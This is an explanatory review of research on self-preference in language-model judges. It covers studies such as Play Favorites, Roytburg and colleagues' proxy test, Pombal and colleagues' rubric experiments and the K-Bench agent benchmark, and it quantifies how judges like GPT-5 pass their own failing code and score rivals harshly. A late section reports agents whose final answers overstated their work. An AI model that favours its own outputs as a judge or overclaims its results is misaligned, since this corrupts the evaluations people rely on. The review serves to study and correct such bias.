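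Replacing the balanced panel of four with a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates changed the outcome for 18.5% of pairs. Favouritism may not explain all of these changes, because different judges also have different preferences and make different errors. Gemma judging alone disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of pairs, largely because it often picked whichever answer came first.

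Awuni and colleagues also compare their 6.7-point lift with the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking based on a model judge. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps. A preference of this size could matter where models' scores are close, though the comparison doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, because the lift and the gaps measure different things.

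The study's implications for current agents are less clear, because all four families date from 2024, the prompts were in English, and the judges read short answers. A judge that can open an agent's files has more evidence than one choosing between two plausible paragraphs, and may rely less on taste.

### Human ratings as the standard

Human ratings can also replace the other judges as the standard. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Three trained people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness, and the nine models then judged all the answers too. In simplified form, the researchers modelled each judge's score as

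$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j H + s_j\,[\text{own answer}] + f_j\,[\text{relative's answer}]$$

where *H* is the average human rating. The term $\delta_j$ covers severity and $\beta_j$ is how strongly the judge responds to quality as humans see it. Each bracket equals 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise, so $s_j$ measures self-preference and $f_j$ measures family preference. For example, if $\delta_j$ is 0, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $s_j$ is 0.25, two answers that humans both rate at 0.5 get 0.40 if another family wrote the answer and 0.65 if the judge did.

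GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave their own answers extra credit. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The smallest Llama model graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Since not every judge shows family preference in every test, a rule against same-vendor judges may prevent a real bias with one vendor and none with another.

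The self-preference was small, about 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. A bias of that size wouldn't matter much to a developer deciding whether a model is good enough, but it is roughly the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which of the two ranks first.

Strong models might look biased as judges here because the human ratings were too coarse. If people give two answers the same rating but one is better, a judge that detects the difference will seem to favour whoever wrote the better answer, and this would happen most often with the strongest models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that imprecise ratings can inflate their estimates, but two of their results suggest this is not the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave extra credit to the older Claude 2, and the pattern was similar when the researchers replaced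 the human ratings with ratings from models in a family excluded from the comparison.

Another problem is that judges and humans may prefer different styles. If a judge favours bullet points more than people do, and its own family uses more of them, the method counts the difference as family preference. That may be right for a benchmark meant to predict what people want, since the family gains either way. But the evaluator can't tell from the result whether the judge is responding to the family or to the bullet points.

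### Newer models

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues tested more recent models on 620 questions that American physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each of the eight then ranked all eight answers, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. Every judge assigns the same eight places, so a judge's severity cannot affect the ranks. The researchers compared the place each judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven gave it.

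All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's two models, at 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and weakest in the smaller Qwen model, at 0.32. In simulated doctor-patient conversations, which are a little closer to an agent's run, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on their length.

The same data show that raw scores can mislead. Besides ranking the answers, each judge scored them from 0 to 5. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher than those judges did. This would happen if Terra scored all answers severely but still favoured its own. The share of rivals a judge ranks below itself can mislead too. The two Qwen judges ranked their own answers below most rivals', so they would appear unbiased by that measure, but they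 still placed those answers higher than the other judges did.

A judge can't rank its own answers above first, which limits how much favouritism a difference in ranks can show. When Claude Opus 5 compared its own answers with its rivals', it preferred its own 99.4% of the time, so it almost always put itself first. The other judges placed it second on average, so the gap of 0.97 places was about as large as it could be. These figures therefore don't show that Opus is a much fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers had more room to rise.

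Ansari and colleagues found a similar effect of 1.27 places when they grouped the judges by family. That average includes each model's ranking of itself, so it doesn't show how much a judge would favour another model from the same family. The study shows that current judges disagree in a way that benefits themselves, but physicians haven't finished checking the answers, so it doesn't show how often the self-rankings are medically wrong.

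Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found bias in the same direction with image captions. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images and scored one another's captions, giving about 1.3 million scores. To remove differences in the judges' severity and the candidates' quality, the researchers rescaled the scores so that every judge had an average of zero and the same spread, then did the same for every candidate. If judges treated their own captions like any others, about half would have scored their own above zero, but all twelve did. Some judges also favoured related models, as LLaVA-1.5 did with others in the LLaVA family.

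*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no clear self-preference in an experiment designed to remove writing style altogether. The researchers gave ten current models a list of 200 ready-made story elements, each a single sentence about an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose 20 elements for a story and did this 30 times. All ten models then scored each of the 300 selections three times, on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which model had made it.

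Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher than other models' selections. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly, so much of its gap reflected quality. After adjusting for severity and quality, the average self-preference was 0.18 points, and it fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. A further analysis of all ten judges, which allowed self-preference to differ between them, again found an average of 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44. A moderate average preference therefore remains possible, and the judges varied a lot, but the large raw gaps were clearly misleading as measures of favouritism.

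The two kinds of task may explain much of the difference between these studies. In the medical test, judges read text that they had written. In the story test, models picked sentences instead of writing text, and the judge saw only their picks. If self-preference comes mainly from wording and layout, it should appear in the medical test and be weaker in the story test.

### Familiarity as an explanation

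Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it writes by choosing tokens that it finds likely.

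The researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They first measured self-preference in eight judges. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

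Part of that difference could come from how hard the comparisons were. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and the few it lost may have been close calls, where even a fair judge would agree with people less often. Roytburg and colleagues address this by checking whether a judge also prefers a similar model's poor answer on the same question.

Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity, which is lower when text is more familiar to a model, in six open models. Most preferred the more familiar answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. At the same level of familiarity, most judges favoured their own text about as much as other models' text. The researchers concluded that self-preference may be a side effect of favouring familiar text, since a judge's own text tends to be familiar to it. They couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest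 bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

If this explanation is right, a judge's vendor is only a rough guide to whether the judge is suitable. A judge from another vendor would help if the agent's writing were less familiar to it than to a judge from the agent's own vendor, which might not be the case if both vendors had trained their models on much the same text.

*Who Judges Matters* tested familiarity by measuring how predictable judges found answers, with perplexities of about 2 for their own family's answers and 4 for other families' (lower means more predictable). When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They warn, for several reasons, against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference.

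In this type of model, the size of an effect can change when another variable is added, even if that variable causes none of the effect. Training might also give a model family a shared writing style and a shared idea of what makes an answer good. A judge would then predict answers from models in its family easily and rate them highly, but the predictability wouldn't cause the high ratings. Predictable answers might also be better in ways that the controls missed, since clear writing is often easy to predict. The measure of predictability also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

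Familiarity probably isn't the full explanation, because the remaining 39% was still statistically significant. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also looked at the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. If familiarity explained everything, judges should treat their own answers and others' alike within that group. On their measure, where 1 means no self-preference, the result was 1.48 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions. The programming result is evidence that something else is involved, while the health result is close to what familiarity alone would predict.

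Chae and colleagues argue more strongly against familiarity as an explanation. Their ten models chose story elements in such recognisable ways that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They reason that each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar, yet the judges showed no clear preference for them. The test is indirect, because none of the models had written the sentences, and a familiar choice of plot elements may not affect a judge the way familiar prose does.

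A judge's belief about who wrote something can also affect its scores. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Scores were 0.43 points higher on average with the first label, whether or not it was true. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer, self-preference instead fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. These judges ranked eight answers together, whereas the story judges scored one selection at a time and were told outright whether it was theirs. Judges in both experiments could also have preferences that don't depend on a label, and in the medical test such preferences accounted for nearly all of the self-preference.

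To establish a cause, an experiment would have to change how familiar an answer is without changing how good it is. Chen and colleagues came close to this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. They measured how much more often a judge preferred its own answers than outside judges preferred those same answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gap fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2 when the answers were rewritten in an "attractive" style. That suggests that style causes some of the preference, at least in a small model. But rewriting changes word choice, sentence length and layout together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of predictability from that of other parts of style.

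## Experiments where the right answer is known

Researchers can use an answer key to check each of a judge's verdicts separately. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge prefers its own correct solution to a rival's wrong one, and unearned when it prefers its own wrong solution to a rival's correct one.

Suppose a judge and a rival answer the same questions. On 40 of them only the judge is right, and on 10 only the rival is. Across these 50 questions, a perfect judge would choose its own answer 40 times. If this judge chooses its own answer 46 times, including all 40 times it was right, then it also preferred its own answer on six of the ten questions it got wrong. That 60% rate shows a larger bias than the small difference between 46 and 40 suggests.

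### How judges treat their own mistakes

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this rate in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. They had 11 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families each compare their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The questions were 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from MMLU, and short Python programming tasks with tests from MBPP+. In each comparison, the judge named the better answer or declared a tie.

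Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, chose its own math answer in 55.2% of comparisons on average, and by the researchers' measure 97.3% of its self-preference was legitimate. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B chose its own answer in 7.9% of comparisons, and about half of its self-preference was legitimate.

The stronger judge was more likely than the weaker one to prefer its own answer when that answer was wrong. When its mathematics answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own 86.2% of the time, compared with 32.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. The rates on MMLU were 73.5% and 30.1%. The trend was less clear in programming, where Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

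The 86.2% comes from very few failures, because a strong model seldom loses to a weak one. It is an average over seven opponents, and the rate was 100% against five of them. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they listed only 20 mathematics failures for this judge.

A judge's average accuracy can hide the effect of its preference for its own work. Qwen2.5-72B picked the right winner in 76.7% of the programming comparisons on average, but in only 42.1% of those against GPT-4o, where its accuracy was lowest. Preferring its own code caused few errors against weak opponents because its code was usually better. A judge that also competes in a benchmark may therefore place weak agents correctly and still be unreliable about its closest rivals.

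### Criteria that a program can check

A judge may pass its own failures simply because it passes most failures. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins therefore compare two rates of false acceptance:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

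A ratio of 1 means that the judge treats its own failures the same as those of unrelated models. "Unrelated" excludes other models in the judge's family. A second ratio uses those models' failures in the numerator instead of the judge's own.

Twelve models from five families produced answers and judged everyone's. One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". The other, LiveCodeBench, has programming problems with hidden tests. The researchers used 177 problems and treated each of their 5,685 tests as a pass-or-fail criterion. The judge had to decide whether the code met it, and running the test gave the reference label. These are some of the results for LiveCodeBench:

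| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio for itself | Ratio for its family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.20 |
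| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.18 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, but it also had by far the largest ratio. It failed only 337 tests itself, so wrongly passing 128 of those failures barely lowered its 97% accuracy, which was measured over tens of thousands of verdicts. An evaluator who checked only overall accuracy would have chosen GPT-5 and missed how often it passed its own failures.

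The only other model in GPT-5's family was gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The family ratio of 11.91 implies that GPT-5 passed about 22% of gpt-oss-120B's failures, compared with 1.9% of failures by unrelated models. A rule that banned only self-judging would still let GPT-5 judge gpt-oss-120B.

A large ratio does not always mean a large error. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of its own model's failures and 0.1% of another model's, its ratio would be 20, almost the same as GPT-5's. But even if both models failed every task, their scores would differ by only 1.9 percentage points.

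GPT-5's rates were much higher than that, but it had few failures to misjudge. Its 128 false acceptances of its own work would add about 2.2 points to its pass rate on these tests. It also passed about 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, which would add about 0.9 points to Claude's pass rate. GPT-5's lead would therefore grow by just over a point. The same rates would distort scores more on a harder benchmark. If both agents failed 40% of tasks, GPT-5 would gain about 15 points and Claude about 2.

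The ratio is also a poor measure of how good a judge is. Gemma 3 27B looks fair at 1.03, but it passed about half of all failures, whoever wrote the code. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of their own failures, and their ratios differ only because GPT-5 passed a much smaller share of other models' failures. An evaluator should therefore look at both rates as well as the ratio.

On IFEval, the ratios were much closer to 1, and only two of the 12 judges clearly favoured themselves. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it had only 32 failures and passed seven of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Some judges caught very few failures. Gemma 3 27B passed 94 of its own 99 failures and 88% of those from unrelated models. A simple program could have caught them, so a criterion can be objective and still be too hard for the judge.

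### Medical answers without an answer key

Pombal and colleagues also studied HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria. It has no answer key for these models' responses, so they used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the standard. They compared each judge's scores with that standard and subtracted the judge's average error to correct for how harsh or lenient the judge is overall.

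Gemma 3 4B then scored its own answers almost 11 points too high on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 overrated its own by 4.6 points. GPT-5 scored its relative gpt-oss-120B 1.5 points too low overall, yet it wrongly gave that model credit 1.37 times as often as it did unrelated models. The overall score can still be too low because it also reflects work that the judge wrongly marks down. GPT-5 therefore favored its own family here too, though much less than on LiveCodeBench.

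Favouritism doesn't explain all of Gemma 3 4B's 11-point shift. It also scored GPT-5, the best model by the majority standard, 12.5 points too low. A weak judge may miss what makes good answers good, which would narrow the gap between strong and weak models and help weak ones, including itself. But Gemma 3 4B raised the two Llama models' scores by less than two points, even though they did worse than it did by the majority standard. Weak judging alone therefore probably doesn't explain the shift.

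Other judges appeared to under-credit their own work. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71, Llama 4 Scout's was 0.80, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.90. When the researchers compared each judge only with models of similar quality, Haiku's ratio rose to 1.13, but Maverick's stayed at 0.71. A low ratio can therefore result from the choice of comparison models, but some judges really do under-credit their own work.

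The standard may hide some bias, since each judge, or another model from its family, was among the five voters. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and gpt-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. An evaluator who tests a judge against a panel that includes the judge's own family may therefore mistake a biased judge for a fair one.

Self-preference also depended on the criterion. It was strongest for conversations about communication, where the odds of over-crediting rose 6.5 times as much when the work was the judge's own, though that estimate is very uncertain (interval about 1.1 to 38). The figure was about 2.1 for both emergency referrals and global health. Criteria that deduct points for a fault, such as "is overly verbose", increased self-preference by only about 8%. The effect was comparatively low for accuracy and instruction-following.

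Length may matter more for agents, whose runs are often long. Across all 12 judges on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's answers and 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to evaluate.

### Outvoting the related judge

Pombal and colleagues tested whether a panel of judges could outvote one judge's self-preference. The panel had the largest or strongest judge from each of the five families. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote cut the ratio for GPT-5's work from 20.15 to 4.18, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where the ratios were already small, none of the individual changes was statistically significant.

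GPT-5's own vote can't fully explain the remaining 4.18. It had one vote in five, so at least two judges from other vendors must also have voted to pass its code each time the panel wrongly passed it. The panel's ratios were only 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick, whose code failed many more tests. The most likely reason is that strong models make subtler mistakes, which judges from every vendor miss.

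The researchers credit the improvement mainly to accurate judges and only slightly to a mix of families. Their evidence is weak. They analysed 2,497 possible panels, but they tried to explain the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's majority vote. Panels with more accurate members had higher self-preference, as one would expect when GPT-5 is the most accurate judge. The result doesn't show how much the mix of vendors on a panel matters.

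### The proxy test

Roytburg and colleagues argue that most earlier measurements confuse self-preference with poor judging. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right. It will then sometimes vote for its own wrong answer, but it might have voted for anyone's. To find out, they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's:

1. They take a question where the judge's answer is worse than a reference model's, according to the answer key.
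2. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the researchers record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. They find other models, called proxies, whose answers to the same question also lose to the reference answer.
4. The judge compares each proxy's answer with the reference answer in the same way.
5. They subtract the average probability of a vote for a proxy from the probability of a vote for the judge's own answer.

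The difference for question *x* is

$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{judge votes for its own losing answer}) - P(\text{judge votes for a proxy's losing answer})$$

A positive average means that the judge rates its own failures higher than the proxies' failures. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own losing answers an average probability of 54.1% and the proxies' about 34%. The 20-point excess is its real self-preference by this test. Llama-3.3-70B showed none, since it gave its own losing answers 21.4% and the proxies' about 25%.

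The researchers repeated four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. For tasks without an answer key, such as translation, neutral models decided which answer was better. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference measured in the earlier designs disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The paper's abstract describes this differently, stating that 51% of examples keep their significance, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". Taken literally, that would mean the surviving results contain most of the self-preference, which is nearly the opposite of what the body of the paper reports. The conclusion states that only 10.4% exceeds the baseline. In a summary for the conference website, Roytburg and colleagues write instead that the sign of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

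The detailed results support the version in the body. They list 54 combinations of judge and task type, and 28 of them (52%) remain significant, so the "examples" in the abstract must be these combinations. Excluding the four news-summary combinations, measured self-preference falls by about 90% on average.

That average can be misleading because it includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge prefers other models' wrong answers to its own. The reduction for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, for example, is 167%. Among the 28 significant results, the average reduction is 75%, which leaves about a quarter of the original figure.

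The table shows the excess in percentage points for some of the judges Chen, Wei and colleagues used. An asterisk marks a statistically significant excess.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 23.3* | 9.0* |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4* |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 | 2.8* | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4* | 17.1* | 0.5 |
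| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0* | 19.3* | 10.3* |

The larger Qwen models showed the most consistent effect, and Llama-3.3-70B showed a large one on MMLU. Gemma-2-9B had no significant excess on these three benchmarks but had one on more open-ended tasks, including 22.9 points on general instructions. So the test confirms an important part of the earlier finding, that unearned self-preference tends to be greater in more capable models.

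GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had negative results on news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found self-preference. GPT-4 gave the proxies' losing summaries about 20 points more than its own losing summaries. But its proxies included newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may still be better than GPT-4's. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 underrated its own summaries.

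The same doubt applies to the whole method, since one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. Roytburg and colleagues found that the proxies' overall success rates were close to the judges', and that leaving out proxies from the judge's own provider made little difference. They also repeated the test using only proxies that had given the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, while Qwen2.5-32B's stayed at about 12, so both judges still preferred their own wording or reasoning when another model had reached the same wrong answer.

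### What survives the objection

Much of the 89.6% reflects how the earlier studies measured self-preference. A judge that tossed a coin would choose its own losing answer half the time, so a measure with no comparison would show 50% unearned self-preference. Two of the smallest Qwen models were close to this on general instructions, with rates of 49.8% and 48.7% and no excess over the proxies. The objection is therefore strong against the raw rates in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, including the 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

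This objection is weaker against Pombal and colleagues, because their ratio includes a comparison with other models. A judge that tossed a coin would pass half of every model's failures, so its ratio would be 1. But the ratio doesn't compare failures on the same tests, and GPT-5's failures were harder to spot than most. About 65% of them were in solutions that the 12 judges often misjudged, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

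The researchers dealt with this in two ways. First, they compared only solutions that judges found about equally difficult. GPT-5's ratio was then between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and zero in the easiest. Second, they used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, which is close to the proxy test. GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.45 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.33 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. Each of these two figures comes from little more than 200 tests and is imprecise, but both confidence intervals lie entirely above 3.

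The panel's ratio for GPT-5's work, 4.18, allows a rough check. If it reflects how hard GPT-5's mistakes are to spot, dividing 20.15 by 4.18 leaves a factor of about 5 due to GPT-5 as the judge. This may be too low because the panel includes GPT-5's vote. Together, these results answer most of the objection for GPT-5's code. The headline ratio of 20 overstates self-preference, but a substantial effect remains.

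That effect could also arise without favouritism, if GPT-5 misread a problem when writing the code and misread it the same way when judging. One result for gpt-oss-120B suggests this is possible, because its ratios imply that it passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures but only 20% of its own, which is odd if it was favouring itself. It may have shared GPT-5's misunderstandings, or GPT-5's mistakes may have been harder to see.

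Another result fits favouritism better. On LiveCodeBench, nine open models also guessed whether they had written each piece of code. Their combined ratio for their own code was 1.88 when they identified it as theirs and 0.72 when they didn't. But a model might label code as its own because the code looks right, and then pass it for the same reason.

The choice of measure also affects whether reasoning before a verdict seems to help. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-7B's preference for its own wrong mathematics answers from 56.9% to 19.3%. When Roytburg and colleagues tested reasoning with their proxies, the excess was lower in 11 of 15 cases but rose sharply on mathematics for two Qwen judges. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, and its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. The ratio can rise even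 when a judge gets better at catching failures, if it improves more on other models' work than on its own.

If a judge is too weak for the task, switching to one from another vendor solves little. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good work and 50% of bad work, whoever produced it. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its runs would score 86%, and one that succeeds on 40% would score 68%. The agents are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 18, so smaller differences between agents could easily become hard to distinguish from noise. A judge from another vendor with the same error rates would give the same scores.

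Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend testing how well a model does the task before using it as a judge, since models that solved the problems better also tended to judge them better. The most capable judge may come from the agent's own vendor, and its verdicts most need checking on problems it gets wrong itself. A weaker judge from another vendor is the better choice only if its extra mistakes distort the ranking less than the same-vendor judge's favouritism or blind spots would.

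## Agent benchmarks scored again by other vendors' judges

Most agent benchmarks have no answer key, so their designers can't count a judge's errors the way researchers did in the coding experiments. But they can have judges from several vendors grade the same runs and see whether the results change. In K-Bench, the choice of judge decides which model comes first. Several other agent benchmarks report that the judge made little difference, although some of their tests had little chance of detecting one.

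### Three judges for every run

Brueckner and colleagues started with 200 randomly drawn user requests and dropped the 22 that at least one model refused, so every model's average covers the same 178 tasks. In August 2026, each of the nine models attempted each task once, with the same tools and software, for a total of 1,602 runs.

OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, xAI's grok-4.5 and Alibaba's qwen3.8-max each graded all the runs. The first two are contestant judges, and Qwen is an outside judge because Alibaba has no model in the ranking. The researchers hid names and the price per token from the judges, since either could have revealed the vendor, but they could not hide writing style. They locked the agents' files during judging and checked afterwards that no judge had changed them.

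The runs cost \$3,649 and the judges' 4,806 assessments cost \$997, so each judge added an average of about 9% to the cost of the runs.

The judges largely agreed on the order of the nine models (W = 0.955), but their average scores spanned about a point. The strictest judge was gpt-5.6-sol (Sol).

The high agreement on order owes a lot to the weaker models. All three judges put the same four models in places six to nine, in the same order, and with pooled scores between 2.78 and 5.84 these models were well behind the leaders. The judges disagreed only about the top five. The pooled score is the average of the three judges' scores:

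| Model | Vendor | Score from Sol | Score from Grok | Score from Qwen | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | OpenAI | 7.90 | 8.01 | 8.20 | 8.04 |
| claude-opus-5 | Anthropic | 6.40 | 8.15 | 8.29 | 7.61 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | OpenAI | 7.17 | 7.49 | 7.71 | 7.46 |
| kimi-k3 | Moonshot AI | 6.15 | 7.54 | 7.81 | 7.17 |
| grok-4.5 | xAI | 6.15 | 7.26 | 7.46 | 6.96 |

Grok and Qwen ranked these five models identically, with Opus first and Sol second. Sol ranked itself first, Luna, from the same vendor, second, and Opus third. For these five models alone, the judges' agreement (W) is only about 0.73. A single agreement figure for a wide field of models can therefore overstate how well judges agree on the order of the top models, which is the order readers are most likely to care about.

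### Which model comes first

In the pooled ranking, Sol leads Opus by 0.42 points. The lead changes with the scores that go into it (differences calculated before rounding):

| Scores used | Sol | Opus | Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 8.04 | 7.61 | 0.42 |
| All except Sol's score for itself | 8.11 | 7.61 | 0.49 |
| Grok and Qwen only | 8.11 | 8.22 | −0.12 |
| Qwen only | 8.20 | 8.29 | −0.09 |

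Trying to correct the result by removing Sol's score for itself makes Sol's lead larger. Sol is a severe judge, and even the score it gave itself was lower than the scores it got from Grok and Qwen. Without that score, Sol's average goes up, while Opus's average still includes the 6.40 from Sol.

If Sol grades neither model, Opus comes first. The pooled result depends on Sol's low score for its closest rival, which a ban on self-judging would not remove. A model that judges a comparison it is competing in can gain as much by underrating a rival as by overrating itself.

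Part of the effect comes from Sol's general severity, which can be removed by subtracting each judge's average over all the runs. With the self-score excluded, this reduces Sol's lead from 0.49 points to 0.18. Some lead remains because 6.40 is a low score for Opus even after allowing for Sol's severity. It is 1.03 points above Sol's average, while Grok and Qwen both scored Opus 1.91 points above theirs.

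Excluding only the judge from each agent's own vendor would not solve the problem either, because OpenAI's judge, Sol, scores more harshly than the others and OpenAI's models would benefit from losing its scores. Luna would rise from 7.46 to 7.60, almost level with Opus on 7.61, although Grok and Qwen both scored Opus more than half a point higher than Luna. Removing Sol as a judge for all models avoids this. Opus then overtakes Sol, and Kimi overtakes Luna for third place.

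Opus's lead of 0.12 under the other two judges is too small to show that it is better than Sol. The 95% confidence interval for Sol's pooled lead runs from 0.20 to 0.64, or about 0.2 points either side of the estimate, and a lead of 0.12 with similar uncertainty would be compatible with a tie. Brueckner and colleagues treat the top of the table as unresolved. Their interval for the pooled lead excludes zero, but it accounts only for how the lead might change with other requests from the same users, not with other judges.

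### Averages and votes

Asked to judge yes or no whether the scientist would be satisfied, all three judges rejected 735 runs and accepted 307. They disagreed on the other 560, or 35% of all runs. In 335 of these, only one judge rejected the run, and that judge was Sol in 311 cases. In the remaining 225, only one judge accepted the run, and that judge was Qwen in 152 cases.

A majority vote on this panel therefore mostly reflects what Grok and Qwen agree on. The same verdicts can put either model first, depending on the voting rule. By majority vote, Opus satisfied the scientist in 75% of its runs and Sol in 71%. If all three judges have to agree, Sol leads by 56% to 23%, because unanimity gives the strictest judge a veto.

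For future editions, Brueckner and colleagues suggest excluding contestants from the panel or adding enough outside judges that contestants can't form a majority. The second option works better when the panel decides by majority vote than when it averages scores. Sol scored itself 1.50 points above Opus, while the other two judges, Grok and Qwen, scored Opus 0.115 points higher on average. It would take 14 judges with that average gap to outweigh Sol in a simple average, but only two to outvote it.

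### Favouritism or a stricter standard

Sol's lead over the average of the other eight models was 2.84 points by its own scores and 2.01 by the other judges' scores, so the difference-in-differences calculation gives it a self-preference of 0.83 points. Grok's self-preference was only 0.11. In each case, the two comparison judges were Qwen and the other contestant. With Qwen as the only comparison judge, the figures are 0.80 for Sol and −0.06 for Grok, so the contrast between them does not depend on using a contestant as a comparison judge.

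The 0.83 is probably too low because the three weakest models were already near the bottom of the scale, so Sol could score them only 0.4 to 0.8 points below the other judges' average. Sol scored four stronger models from other vendors (Opus, Kimi, Grok and Gemini 3.6 Flash) 1.53 points below that average, but Luna only 0.43 below and itself 0.21 below. Relative to those four models, Sol's scores favored Luna by 1.10 points and Sol itself by 1.32.

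Family preference would produce this pattern. The pattern also fits the experiment on physicians' questions, where GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest self-preference of eight judges. But differences in overclaiming could also explain it. K-Bench's judges tagged runs whose final answer overstated how good, complete or certain the work was. They applied this tag in 6.4% of assessments of Sol and 9.7% of those of Luna, but in at least 27% for every other model, including 32.6% for Opus.

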